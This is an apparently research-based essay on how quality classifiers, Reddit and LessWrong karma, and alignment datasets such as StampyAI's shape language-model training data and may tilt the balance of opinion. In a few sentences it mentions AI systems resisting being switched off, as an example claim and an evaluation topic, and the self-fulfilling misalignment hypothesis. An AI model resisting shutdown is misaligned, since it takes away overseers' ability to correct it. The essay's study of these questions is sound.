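The two results may be compatible because the tests differ. SHP's warning concerns predicting which comment the members of another subreddit will like, which depends partly on local taste. Many of the tests in *WorldPM* measure whether a model can pick the answer that is correct, relevant or free of planted mistakes, and people on most question-and-answer sites reward those qualities. Training on more votes steadily improved the models' ability to spot flawed answers and helped larger models recognise correct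 ones, but it did not clearly improve results on tests of subjective preference.

On this reading, a model trained on votes learns both what makes an answer good in general and what a particular community likes, but the latter doesn't generalize well. Developers would probably have to use votes cast on alignment posts for a forum's opinions on the subject to enter a model as preference data. None of SHP's 18 subreddits is devoted to AI, and programming and mathematics dominate Stack Exchange.

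Researchers also disagree about whether the vote margin between two answers matters. *VPO* (2024) uses SHP's vote counts to set how strongly a model should prefer one answer to another, so a narrow margin counts for less than a wide one. SHP's builders also suggest favoring pairs in which one score is at least double the other. But when *WorldPM* sorted its pairs by the difference in score, pairs that differed by 1 or 2 points trained models about as well as pairs that differed by 11 or more. This may be because votes on Stack Exchange, where *WorldPM* got its pairs, are less noisy than the Reddit votes in SHP.

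SHP was still in use in 2026. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used its pairs for training and then scored the results with SteamSHP, a preference model trained partly on SHP. Reddit votes therefore shaped the training data and, in part, the scores, so a model could do well by learning what Reddit users like, whether or not other people would agree.

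### What the largest developers disclose

At least one major developer has used votes in post-training. Alibaba's Qwen team added the preference model from *WorldPM* to its internal training process and reported gains of 4% to 8% on its own tests.

The companies that train the most capable models do not publish their filters. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues found that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, in some cases not even its size. Companies that let anyone download their models can be nearly as secretive. In 2025, Gohari and colleagues noted that the datasets behind Llama 3 and Mixtral were unavailable and that little was known about how their developers had made them.

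OpenAI described its use of Reddit votes for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in some detail, but those descriptions don't show what it does now. The DCLM classifier is free to download, and a laboratory could use it, train a private version on better examples, or rely on quality grades from a language model. An outsider would find it very hard to tell which method a laboratory had used.

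## Whose writing does a quality filter favour?

Outsiders can't inspect a laboratory's private filter, but they can study others of the same type. OpenAI described the GPT-3 classifier in enough detail for researchers to rebuild it, and several newer classifiers are free to download. Anyone can run one over texts whose authors are known and see whose writing scores highest.

### High school newspapers

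Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter. They used about 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good text, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as examples of ordinary text. The classifier distinguished the two with about 92% accuracy on text not used in training.

They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The articles are all roughly the same kind of writing, and the team used each school's address to look up local house prices, education levels and population. An article's score is the classifier's probability that it is high quality, given here out of 100. For 968 of the schools, they used regression to estimate how the score changes with one factor while the others stay fixed.

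| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County population 14 percentage points more urban | 1 point |
| 17 percentage points more adults with a degree | 1 point |
| Local homes worth twice as much | 1 point |
| Four times as many students | 1 point |
| Public instead of private | 1.5 points |

Each effect is small, and together these factors explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. But advantages tend to coincide, so a large school in a rich, educated city could score well above a small one in a poor rural county.

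In another version of the regression, the team added the county's Republican vote share in 2016. A share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a score about 1.1 points lower, and house prices and rural population no longer had a clear effect. This does not establish political bias, because the vote share measures how the students' neighbours voted rather than what the articles argued. It is also so closely correlated with rural location that their effects are hard to separate by regression. Gururangan and colleagues thought wealth and geography were the more plausible explanation.

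The articles' own features affected their scores more than the neighbourhood did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Each doubling in length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. If the same pattern held for essays about AI, a 4,000-word essay would score about 26 points more than a 500-word one on the same subject, far more than the 5 points it would lose for using the first person. This is a long extrapolation from school journalism, but it gives a rough idea of how much a filter might reward the long essays common on LessWrong.

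### Software engineers and home inspectors

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of writers, using 10.3 million websites with an "About" page. The researchers used that page to work out the owner's interests, occupation and location, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site, six for quality and four for detecting English.

One of the quality classifiers was trained on pages linked on Reddit, as was the classifier behind the Pile. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages would retain 43% of game developers' pages, 35% of data scientists' and 34% of software engineers', compared with about 10% for each group if occupation made no difference. Removing only the bottom 10% would eliminate 31% of home inspectors' pages and 25% of estate agents'.

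The classifier trained on Wikipedia favoured different pages, keeping about a third of those by sopranos, conductors and composers. Across the quality classifiers, a site's topic generally affected its score more than its location or whether it belonged to a person or an organisation. Pages by people in prestigious occupations also scored slightly higher.

Alignment writing shares much of its vocabulary with software and data science, so a classifier trained on Reddit links would probably score it well whatever it argued. But sites that resembled personal blogs did worse than average under the same classifier. A LessWrong essay has features of both kinds of writing, and the study doesn't measure their combined effect.

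### What the scores fail to track

Gururangan and colleagues compared their rebuilt filter with three other standards for judging writing, and its ratings agreed poorly with all of them. The comparison matters because a filter could favour software engineers and still identify good writing.

- **Accuracy.** They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated as reliable and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 93 out of 100.
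- **Literary prizes.** Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, nonfiction and novels scored well. Poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.
- **Exam marks.** On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The essay question mattered far more. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 74, and essays about guided tours averaged 5.

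The result on accuracy is unsurprising for a filter that scores text only by its wording, since a false news story can use the same words as a true one.

The DCLM paper, which introduced the classifier trained on OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five, compared filters more directly with human judgement. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors rated 499 random web pages as good or bad for training a language model, with three ratings per page. The raters agreed with each other 71% of the time. The paper then measured how often each filter scored a page rated good above one rated bad. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time.

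The best and worst of the word-based classifiers both matched people's judgments about 73% of the time, although the models trained on their selections differed in ability. A filter that used a language model to rate text matched people's judgments more often, about 82% of the time, but produced a weaker model than several of the word-based classifiers. The team suspected that people choose text that is too uniform. The task was also odd, since few people can reliably tell which web pages are useful for training a language model.

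In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their own classifier on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's. It gave a readable article about companies' donations during the Covid pandemic a 0% probability of being high quality, and gave some meaningless strings of text 100%. They don't say how common such cases are, and they were proposing a rival filter, so the examples can't show how often the classifier fails. The low score for news is still surprising, because the rebuilt GPT-3 filter favoured news. Seo and colleagues suggest that news is common in web crawls but rare in OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of ordinary web text.

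The arithmetic of classification supports this explanation. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary examples, would give page x the score:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x))

Here p_good(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set, and p_crawl(x) is how common it is in the crawl. Suppose one type of page makes up 8% of the reference set and 4% of the crawl, so it scores 8/12, or 0.67. Another type makes up 2% of the reference set but 0.1% of the crawl, so it scores 2/2.1, or 0.95. The second type ranks higher even though the first is four times as common in the reference set. A page therefore scores best if it is unlike the rest of the web, and well-written news can score lower because the crawl contains so much of it.

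Nait Saada and colleagues found signs of this in trained models. Stricter filtering with several reference sets improved results on school science questions but made the model worse at predicting the reference text. They concluded that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and that the scores measure something closer to similarity of style or subject than to general quality.

They also found a classifier that favoured short documents because its good examples, from a dataset called OpenOrca, were shorter than typical web pages. The bias disappeared only when the team matched the lengths of the ordinary examples to those of the good ones. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter had the opposite bias, favouring long documents. A long forum essay could therefore score high on one filter and low on another, regardless of what it argues.

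### The same page in a different style

In all of these comparisons, different people wrote about different things, so style and content varied together. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, came closer to isolating style. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages like Wikipedia articles, changing only the presentation and keeping the information. They then scored both versions of each page with three classifiers meant to rate educational value from 0 to 5.

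| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |

With a cutoff of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave the rewritten pages higher average scores in all 26 subject areas tested, from science to books and literature.

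Besides changing the style, the rewriting model may have removed clutter or made confused explanations clearer, which a good educational filter should reward. But the classifiers had learned from a language model's grades, which appear to have been generous. When master's students graded 100 pages using the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

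None of these three classifiers uses votes directly. Replacing upvoted examples with a language model's grades may avoid the tastes of Reddit users, but it introduces a different preference for style.

### From style to opinion

The evidence so far shows quality filters favouring certain subjects, formats, styles and social backgrounds. None of it shows a filter favouring one opinion over another, which is the worry about alignment forums. *Organize the Web* (2025) helps separate some of these preferences. It sorts web pages by topic and by format, which covers their style, purpose and the kind of site they appear on. Neither label records which side of an argument a page takes, so two forum essays on whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control could have the same topic and format but reach opposite conclusions.

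A filter that ignores stance can still change the balance of opinion if the two sides tend to write differently. Suppose there are 1,000 essays for a claim and 1,000 against it, and more of the essays for it are in a style the filter selects for. The filter keeps half of the essays in that style and a tenth of the rest, whatever they argue.

| | For the claim | Against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Essays in the favoured style | 600 | 300 |
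| Essays in other styles | 400 | 700 |
| Essays kept | 340 | 220 |

The two sides started out equal, but 61% of the remaining essays support the claim. A model trained on them would learn from a majority that the filter had created by accident.

A style filter is less likely to matter for disputes within a forum. Two LessWrong members who disagree about the difficulty of alignment probably write in much the same way, so the filter would barely change the balance between them. It could matter more between the forum and critics who write newspaper columns, academic papers or short social media posts. Which side it favours would depend on the reference set. A filter like GPT-3's might help the columnists, while one like DCLM's might hurt them and favour anyone who writes patient explanations.

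A filter that rewards length could also favour one side within a forum if the dataset stores comments as separate documents, as Dolma does. It would keep more of the long posts than of the short objections beneath them, even if readers had given both the same number of votes.

Vocabulary complicates the distinction because some terms imply an opinion. A writer who keeps using the phrase "AI hype" has more or less taken a side, and a classifier that counts words could respond to the phrase itself. None of these studies measured how much that matters.

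### How to test for a preference between opinions

A direct test would use pairs of essays for and against the same claim, such as "advanced AI is likely to resist being switched off", matched in length, format and technical detail. Researchers could start from real essays and have a language model rewrite both sides in one style, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did with web pages. People would then check that each rewrite made its argument about as well as the original, since the model might do better with the side it had seen more often in training.

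For each pair i, the researchers would calculate:

d_i = s(essay for) − s(essay against)

If the average difference is close to zero, the filter scores the two opinions about equally when the style is the same. A clear difference in one direction would be evidence that it favours one opinion. The researchers should also score the original, unmatched essays. If those show a large gap and the matched pairs don't, style explains most of it. The result for the original essays matters too, because a model trains on those essays and their balance affects it whatever the cause.

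The number of pairs needed depends on how much the score differences vary. If they had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the 0-to-5 scale, about 800 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 points. Builders keep only the essays that score above a cutoff, so the researchers should also count the pairs in which one essay passes and the other fails. The test would cost little because several of the classifiers are public and small.

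None of the filter studies described above ran this test, although Gururangan and colleagues had suitable material. The exam essays they used responded to debatable statements, such as whether young people enjoy life more than older people. They compared filter scores by question and by exam mark, but not by the side each student took.

The closest evidence on stance is about political leaning. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from several training sets and used language models to label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral. The last column gives the number of left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

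| Training set | Use | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining for Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining for Olmo 3 | 1.66 |

The Pile has the highest ratio and also relied heavily on Reddit votes. Reddit's users leaned liberal in 2016, when 43% described themselves as liberal and 19% as conservative, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite. Reliance on Reddit votes may not explain the Pile's ratio, though, because RefinedWeb's is nearly as high and it used simple rules instead of a quality classifier. Olmo's midtraining set is also more heavily filtered than its pretraining set, yet it leans left slightly less.

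Ceron and colleagues also compared how far documents in each set supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as more welfare spending or tighter limits on migration. The four sets in the table had very similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.96. All four leaned the same way on every issue, though how strongly they leaned differed on some, especially foreign policy and free-market economics. The researchers took this to mean that curation has a limited effect on the overall direction of political opinion.

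The comparison is only indirect evidence about filters, because the training sets also differ in their sources and dates. A cleaner study would label the same kinds of documents in a single crawl before and after applying one filter. To study writing about alignment, it would also need far more documents on the subject than a random sample of the web is likely to contain.

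## How do LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts get into datasets?

A random sample of the web contains very little writing about AI alignment, so people who want a lot of it usually download posts directly from the forums. Five researchers did this in 2022 at the AI Safety Camp, where teams of volunteers work on AI safety projects (Kirchner, Smith et al., 2022, *Researching Alignment Research*). They wanted to map a field whose members publish in so many places that newcomers struggle to get an overview.

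One dataset of alignment research includes Alignment Forum posts, papers from arXiv (a site where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal), and other material such as books, newsletters and transcripts of talks. It counts the Alignment Forum posts as alignment research, and it also includes posts from LessWrong as a whole, but only as a baseline. It includes every post from both forums except those tagged as events, and its description mentions no minimum karma.

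Votes therefore had no direct part in choosing what went into the first version, but the Forum's members and administrators did, because they control what appears there. Leaving out the Forum would have missed much of the field. *Unintentional AI Safety Research* reports that about half of the researchers surveyed in 2022 by Thibodeau and colleagues called it their main platform for sharing research.

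The alignment dataset project was also connected to people who build general training sets. *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), the description released with version 1.0 in June of that year, asked contributors to join a chat channel hosted by EleutherAI, the group behind the Pile.

### Five clusters of research

To map the field, Kirchner and colleagues gave each article's title and abstract to SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute that turns a scientific text into a list of numbers. Articles on similar subjects get similar numbers. A second program reduced the lists to points on a flat map, and the researchers then grouped the articles with a method called k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats. The aim is to make this sum small:

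J(k) = Σ ‖x_i − c_i‖²

Here x_i is the position of article i and c_i is the centre of its group. The sum always shrinks as k grows, so the researchers looked for the point where adding another group stopped helping much, and settled on five:

- **Agent alignment** deals with systems that act in an environment, usually trained with rewards.
- **Alignment foundations** tries to work out clear concepts and formal theory.
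- **Tool alignment** deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- **AI governance** covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
- **Value alignment** tries to find out what people prefer and keep AI systems from acting against it.

Most of the work in the foundations cluster was on the Alignment Forum. The cluster contained most of the field's seminal writing but had few connections to the agent and tool clusters. Its authorship was also the most unequal of the five clusters by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has written the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person has written nearly all of them. Kirchner and colleagues concluded that a fairly small number of people were driving this research and that it remained insular. Across the Forum and arXiv together, six researchers had more than 60 articles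 each.

This kind of concentration can affect a model even when the dataset isn't filtered by votes. If a builder takes every post from a site, an author with 100 posts of middling karma contributes far more text than one with three high-karma posts. An early consensus could then dominate the dataset because the people who held it wrote a lot.

The map has some weaknesses. The researchers skimmed the articles in each cluster before naming it, and they warn that forum posts and papers are formatted differently, which biases the numbers SPECTER produces. Some of the distance between the foundations cluster and the others may therefore come from this difference in format. The categories have still been used outside the forums, in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), which organises its own account of alignment research around the five clusters.

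### How forum posts helped define alignment research

In the first results, forum posts were increasing quickly, but papers on arXiv seemed to be declining. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection was missing newer papers, because they had started it from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and added to it cautiously by hand. They trained a classifier to find the missing papers.

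As positive examples they used the arXiv papers they had already accepted as alignment research. The negative examples were papers that those papers cited, which are often about machine learning but not about alignment. Like GPT-3's quality filter, the classifier used learned weights to give a score between 0 and 1. Here the weights w apply to a paper's SPECTER numbers x, b is a constant, and the formula is called logistic regression:

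p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. They then used it to estimate the probability that each paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category was about alignment. After looking at how Alignment Forum posts scored and skimming the relevant papers, they chose a cutoff of 75% as a compromise between letting in unrelated papers and missing relevant ones.

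The classifier's training examples included no forum posts, but Alignment Forum posts helped set its cutoff, on the assumption that most of them are alignment research. Papers have no karma, so they were not filtered by it. A paper on a related subject that used another field's vocabulary had to resemble the accepted papers closely enough to pass the cutoff.

With the new papers included, the number of arXiv publications was also rising rapidly. The new papers filled some of the gap between the foundations and agent clusters, which suggests that the original collection made the Forum's theorists look more isolated than they were.

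The classifier had less effect on the text available for training. In an early version of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the maintainers included the full text of a paper the classifier found only if somebody had labelled it by hand as alignment research. The loading code skips any entry without text, so it would have left out the unlabelled papers.

### What "selected posts" means

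Volunteers at StampyAI, who run the AI safety question-and-answer website AISafety.info, now maintain the dataset. Their card for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 documents. File sizes from a listing of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, taken at a different time, show roughly how the text is divided between sources.

| Source | File size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 117 MB | 27% |
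| Alignment Forum | 80.2 MB | 18% |
| Individually chosen documents | 69.8 MB | 16% |
| LessWrong | 56.4 MB | 13% |
| Blogs | 56 MB | 13% |
| EA Forum | 28.7 MB | 7% |
| YouTube | 21.1 MB | 5% |
| Other | 10.7 MB | 2% |

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong together make up about 31% of the total, and adding the EA Forum brings the three forums' share to 38%. Some of the blogs belong to the same circle of writers, including Yudkowsky's site and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's.

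The card describes the LessWrong and EA Forum material as "selected posts" but doesn't explain how they were selected. The selection could be based on a minimum karma, a topic tag, or somebody's judgement. O'Connell's loading code doesn't check karma. It rejects entries that have no text, or whose ID is missing or repeated. But the code only reads files produced by a separate scraper, which could have filtered posts by karma or tag.

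The file sizes narrow the possibilities a little. Another LessWrong dataset, described below, contains 54 million words, or roughly 300 MB of text. StampyAI's LessWrong file is less than a fifth of that size, and its LessWrong and Alignment Forum files together are less than half. Removing only posts with negative karma could not explain the difference, because just 4.1% of LessWrong posts had a negative score in May 2026. The maintainers either selected posts by topic, set a fairly high karma requirement, or did both. Selecting by topic would make sense for a dataset about alignment, since LessWrong also has posts about dating and board games.

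The dataset stores each forum post's karma and number of votes in separate fields. The early loading code also had a field called omega_karma, presumably for the Alignment Forum's separate score. Training on the text field alone leaves out the scores, but a builder could later use them to drop every post below 50 karma with one line of code. StampyAI's dataset card would not show that this had been done.

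### A warning about doom

StampyAI's card advises caution when training generative models on the dataset because LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". The early version that O'Connell edited has almost the same warning.

The maintainers don't give a count or say what the right weight would be. They might mean that LessWrong discusses extinction more often than other alignment writing does, which could be checked by labelling a sample of posts and papers. Or they might mean that LessWrong discusses it more often than the evidence justifies, which depends on how dangerous AI is, a question the forum's members are debating.

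The warning is about LessWrong's writing as a whole and doesn't mention votes. If it is right, a model could learn the emphasis on doom from a dataset that ignored karma. A karma filter would make the problem worse only if high-scoring posts were gloomier than low-scoring ones on the same subject. The warning also names only LessWrong, although everything on the Alignment Forum appears there too.

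### The missing comments

StampyAI's dataset leaves out comments. O'Connell's code skips them because replies can be nested to any depth, which doesn't fit Hugging Face's table format. In 2026, under the LessWrong post *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, someone who works on the scraper wrote that it didn't collect comments, that adding them was a major item on the to-do list, and that the copy on Hugging Face was out of date.

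A dataset with only LessWrong's posts would omit about three fifths of the site's writing. According to *lesswrong 260509*, a full crawl from May 2026, the site had 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106 words, or about 61 million words of posts and 96 million words of comments.

Objections are lost along with supportive comments, as they are in open copies of WebText, which leave out replies. Here the cause is a table format and a volunteer's unfinished task. Some objections also appear as separate posts, which a posts-only dataset can keep.

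*Preparing for AI-Assisted Alignment Research*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that comments could help teach an AI to judge and improve its own ideas. Training a model on comments as well as posts would expose it to people attacking arguments and authors changing their minds, in addition to finished arguments. LessWrong members had retracted 10,239 of the comments in the May 2026 crawl, about 1 in 90.

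### Who has used the dataset

Jacques Thibodeau, one of the five researchers who built the original dataset, wrote in a short note about two years later that somebody on OpenAI's alignment team had used it and that, "as far as I know", Anthropic had used it for evaluations. Thibodeau was well placed to hear about such uses but gave no details. The note doesn't show that either company trained a model on the data, since the person at OpenAI could have used it to search the literature, and evaluations test a model rather than train it.

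Evaluations can also carry a community's assumptions by determining what counts as bad behaviour. If the test questions come from forum posts about AI systems that resist being switched off, developers will measure that resistance and try to reduce it, even if the training data contains no forum posts.

The best-documented use is the retrieval-based chatbot on AISafety.info. The volunteers who built it say they split each document into short passages and store them in a database that can be searched by meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning, adds them to the prompt, and has a language model write an answer with links to the sources. The chatbot can therefore repeat a LessWrong argument that its underlying model was never trained on. Passages are chosen for their similarity to the question, and the volunteers' description doesn't mention karma.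 But if ten posts make the same argument in slightly different words, several may be retrieved together and crowd out a single dissenting post.

One of the first things people wanted to do with the dataset was search it. *AI Alignment Literature*, a September 2022 blog post by a Stampy volunteer, describes a new project to make the dataset searchable for alignment researchers.

Other datasets also draw on this one. *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a collection on Hugging Face, includes a corpus of documents labelled by whether they concern AI alignment and what attitude they take. The name refers to self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that training on text that predicts bad behaviour by AI makes models behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models on different amounts of text about AI.

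A preview of the corpus shows 17 documents, all labeled "Unrelated". Eight are from LessWrong-43k, another collection of LessWrong posts; three are from StampyAI's dataset; and six are web pages from DCLM, the web dataset filtered with the classifier trained on Explain Like I'm Five. LessWrong-43k seems to cover the whole site, since the eight documents include a question about the rules of checkers, advice on software and an announcement for a community weekend.

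One of the 17 is *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, which discusses AI at length. The longest text in the corpus is about 45,000 characters, far shorter than the book, so the label may apply to an extract that starts with the copyright page. Labels like these help sort large amounts of text but can be wrong about individual documents, especially long ones.

The preview has columns for each document's source, text, category, attitude, and whether it is a target for filtering, but none for karma, the vote score. StampyAI had kept the scores, but the next builder left them out. Anyone who wanted to train on only the popular posts in this corpus would have to match each one with its score again.

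### Other collections of LessWrong posts

At least two other public datasets contain large parts of the site. Harley-ml's *lesswrong* contains 26,517 posts from 2009 onwards, with 54 million words or 96.4 million tokens, for pretraining and fine-tuning language models. Its description gives no selection rule. The posts average 2,035 words, compared with 1,324 in the May 2026 crawl. The dataset has only 58% as many posts as the crawl but almost 90% as many words, so if both count words in similar ways, the missing posts must be mostly short. The loss of a short announcement or link is less likely to matter than the loss of a short objection to somebody's essay, but a length rule would remove both.

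The May 2026 crawl is much closer to complete. It covers all posts visible on LessWrong without logging in, except unlisted posts and the brief notes that the site calls shortform. It has no quality filter and includes the 1,904 posts with negative scores. It records the score, vote count and date of each post and comment, and which comment each reply responds to, so researchers could reconstruct whole arguments and see how readers voted on each side.

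The five most prolific of the crawl's 6,581 post authors wrote 4,401 posts, nearly 10% of the total. Yudkowsky wrote the most, with 1,048. Many more people (22,139) wrote comments, which is another reason to expect a dataset without comments to represent the most committed members best.

A builder who didn't trust karma could use other fields in the crawl. LessWrong's staff had put 49% of the posts on the front page and chosen 738 (1.6%) to promote as "curated" posts. A dataset made from the curated posts would depend more on the staff's taste than on the voters', although the staff are probably more likely to notice popular posts.

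The crawl's page recorded only 69 downloads in a month, and a download doesn't mean that anyone trained a model on the data. These datasets show that LessWrong text is easy to obtain in bulk, but they are little evidence of what the largest developers use.

*LessWrong-Amplify-Instruct* is a set of instruction data made from scraped LessWrong posts. A LessWrong commenter attributes it to Nous Research, a group that releases open models. Developers use instruction data in post-training, where a few thousand examples can visibly change how a model answers. If a builder chose the source posts by karma, the votes would help determine which writing the model imitates.

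### What an ordinary crawl collects

An ordinary web crawl can save LessWrong posts regardless of their karma. But a crawler that can't save everything may reach heavily linked posts first, and popular posts probably have more links pointing to them.

The same essay can also appear on several sites. The May 2026 crawl gives two addresses for every post, one on LessWrong and one on its mirror, GreaterWrong. Posts on the Alignment Forum have a third. Many authors also publish on their own blogs. For example, a LessWrong essay on expected utility in the labelled corpus begins with a note that it is cross-posted from the blog Hands and Cities. An author who wants to keep an essay out of training would therefore have to consider more than one website.

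The amount of text is small by pretraining standards. If a model trained once on each post in Harley-ml's dataset during a run as long as Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens), LessWrong posts would make up about 1 token in 61,000. Adding all the comments and using the May 2026 word counts would raise the share to roughly 1 in 21,000. In both cases, most of the LessWrong text would be about subjects other than AI.

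Writing about AI in general is far more common than LessWrong text. Tice and colleagues used a list of words and names to filter such writing out of the web pages they trained on, which removed 9.3% of the tokens. The list covered ordinary discussion of AI and evil machines from science fiction, so it was meant to catch much more than alignment research. It probably also caught pages that mention AI only in passing. LessWrong's share under these assumptions is less than a thousandth of the amount removed. If models have learned to associate AI with danger, they could have learned it from the many news stories, films and arguments on other sites.

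### Have models learned LessWrong text?

LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts have very probably got into training datasets, though the published evidence is weaker than one might expect. The largest developers keep their training data private, so people have mostly tried to infer the answer from what models can do.

One LessWrong member wrote that Claude could give details of the member's own posts without searching the web. Another said that models could write a plausible list of comments under a post, naming well-known members and imitating what each would typically say. A third cautioned that a model trained on text *about* LessWrong is hard to distinguish from one trained on text *from* it.

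That objection is fairly strong when the evidence is general knowledge of the site, since anyone who has read enough newspaper articles could explain that LessWrong's users are interested in rationality and worried about AI. It is weaker when the evidence is imitations of individual commenters, because hardly anyone outside the forum describes how a particular member argues. But the evidence from imitations is anecdotal and lacks a comparison. A person who already knows the commenters may recognise them too readily, and a model can guess a likely opinion without having read the person's work.

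A better test would look for memory of exact wording. Researchers could take a passage x from an obscure comment, write a version x′ with the same meaning in different words, and calculate how much harder the model finds the second:

d = L(x′) − L(x)

L is the model's average loss per token, which is low when the model predicts the text well. A positive d isn't enough to show that the model was trained on the comments, because the original wording may be more natural than a paraphrase. The researchers would need to repeat the test on comments written after the model's training data ended. If d is clearly larger for the older comments, the model was probably trained on their exact words. The probabilities needed for this test aren't available for many commercial models. In those cases, researchers could turn off web search, give the model the first half of a passage, and check how much of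 the rest it reproduces.

Researchers could also use the 1,904 posts with negative scores to test for a karma filter. If a model has memorized those posts about as well as slightly positive ones of the same age and length, its developers can't have removed every post with a negative score. If it has memorized them less well, a filter may have favoured the more popular posts, or other people may have quoted those posts and left more copies on the web.

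Such indirect methods are unnecessary for models with open training data. Anyone can search the data for LessWrong's address, those of its mirrors, and a few distinctive sentences, then compare the scores of posts that are in the data with those of posts missing from it. That comparison would show whether the filters favour posts that LessWrong readers liked, even when no one deliberately filtered by LessWrong karma.

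## Do forum votes favour early views, and would a filter amplify them?

A LessWrong member's karma determines how much their votes count, and it is the sum of the karma on everything they have written. The weights of ordinary votes differ by at most one point, but strong votes range from 1 to 16 points, according to a guide by jimrandomh and other LessWrong members.

| Voter's karma | Value of a strong vote |
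|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

Voting power grows much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from a member with 500,000 karma is worth less than three times as much as one from a member with 1,000. The weights can still reverse a result. Suppose 12 newcomers upvote a post with ordinary votes worth 1 point each, and five established members downvote it, four with ordinary votes worth 2 points each and one with a strong vote worth 10. The post gains 12 points and loses 18, although 12 of the 17 voters upvoted it.

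Members earn karma by writing things that earlier voters liked, so people who share the early members' tastes can more easily gain heavier votes. People who joined early have also had more time to collect karma. This doesn't prove that established members vote against new ideas, since someone could have earned 25,000 karma by disagreeing with other members in interesting ways.

Posts by established authors may also start with more points. In July 2018, LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* announced that comments would begin with an ordinary upvote from their author, while posts would still begin with a strong upvote. If posts still work this way, a newcomer's post starts at 1 point and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10. A post by an author with only 100 karma would pass a cutoff of 3 before anyone else had voted.

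### A smaller electorate on the Alignment Forum

Alignment Forum karma comes from fewer people than LessWrong karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ, when someone who can vote on the Forum votes on a Forum post on LessWrong, both scores change. Other LessWrong members can change only the LessWrong score. A builder who filtered by Forum karma would therefore depend on the taste of a group that largely chooses its own members.

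A survey from the AI Alignment Forum's launch in 2018 gives some idea of that taste. The team asked 34 people who had been using the test version how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, from 1 (about once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). Theoretical research in the style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute averaged 4.4, machine learning research in the style of OpenAI's or DeepMind's safety teams averaged 4.2, and general forecasting about advanced AI averaged 2.2. Voters with these preferences would favour some subjects over others but treat the two main styles of research almost equally. The survey didn't cover disputed opinions, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

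### Do heavier votes protect old opinions?

*Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a post on LessWrong, argues that weighted votes protect established people, and that big names are overrepresented on the front page and at the top of comment sections. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, says that site's weighted votes let a fairly small number of people influence what everyone sees and may make groupthink worse. One of LessWrong's developers has defended the weights because they give scores some stability. Without them, when a post becomes popular outside the site, its score depends mostly on whoever turns up to vote.

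The EA Forum post also describes an effect that works against early writing. Members' votes count for more as they gain karma, so recent posts collect more points than old ones. A commenter on *History of LessWrong*, a collection of graphs about the site, suggests that heavier votes and changes to self-upvoting explain a shift in LessWrong's scores. A filter with the same cutoff for every year would be harder for posts from 2010 to pass than for posts from 2025. Early views could still do well if recent posts repeat them.

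### What a single upvote does

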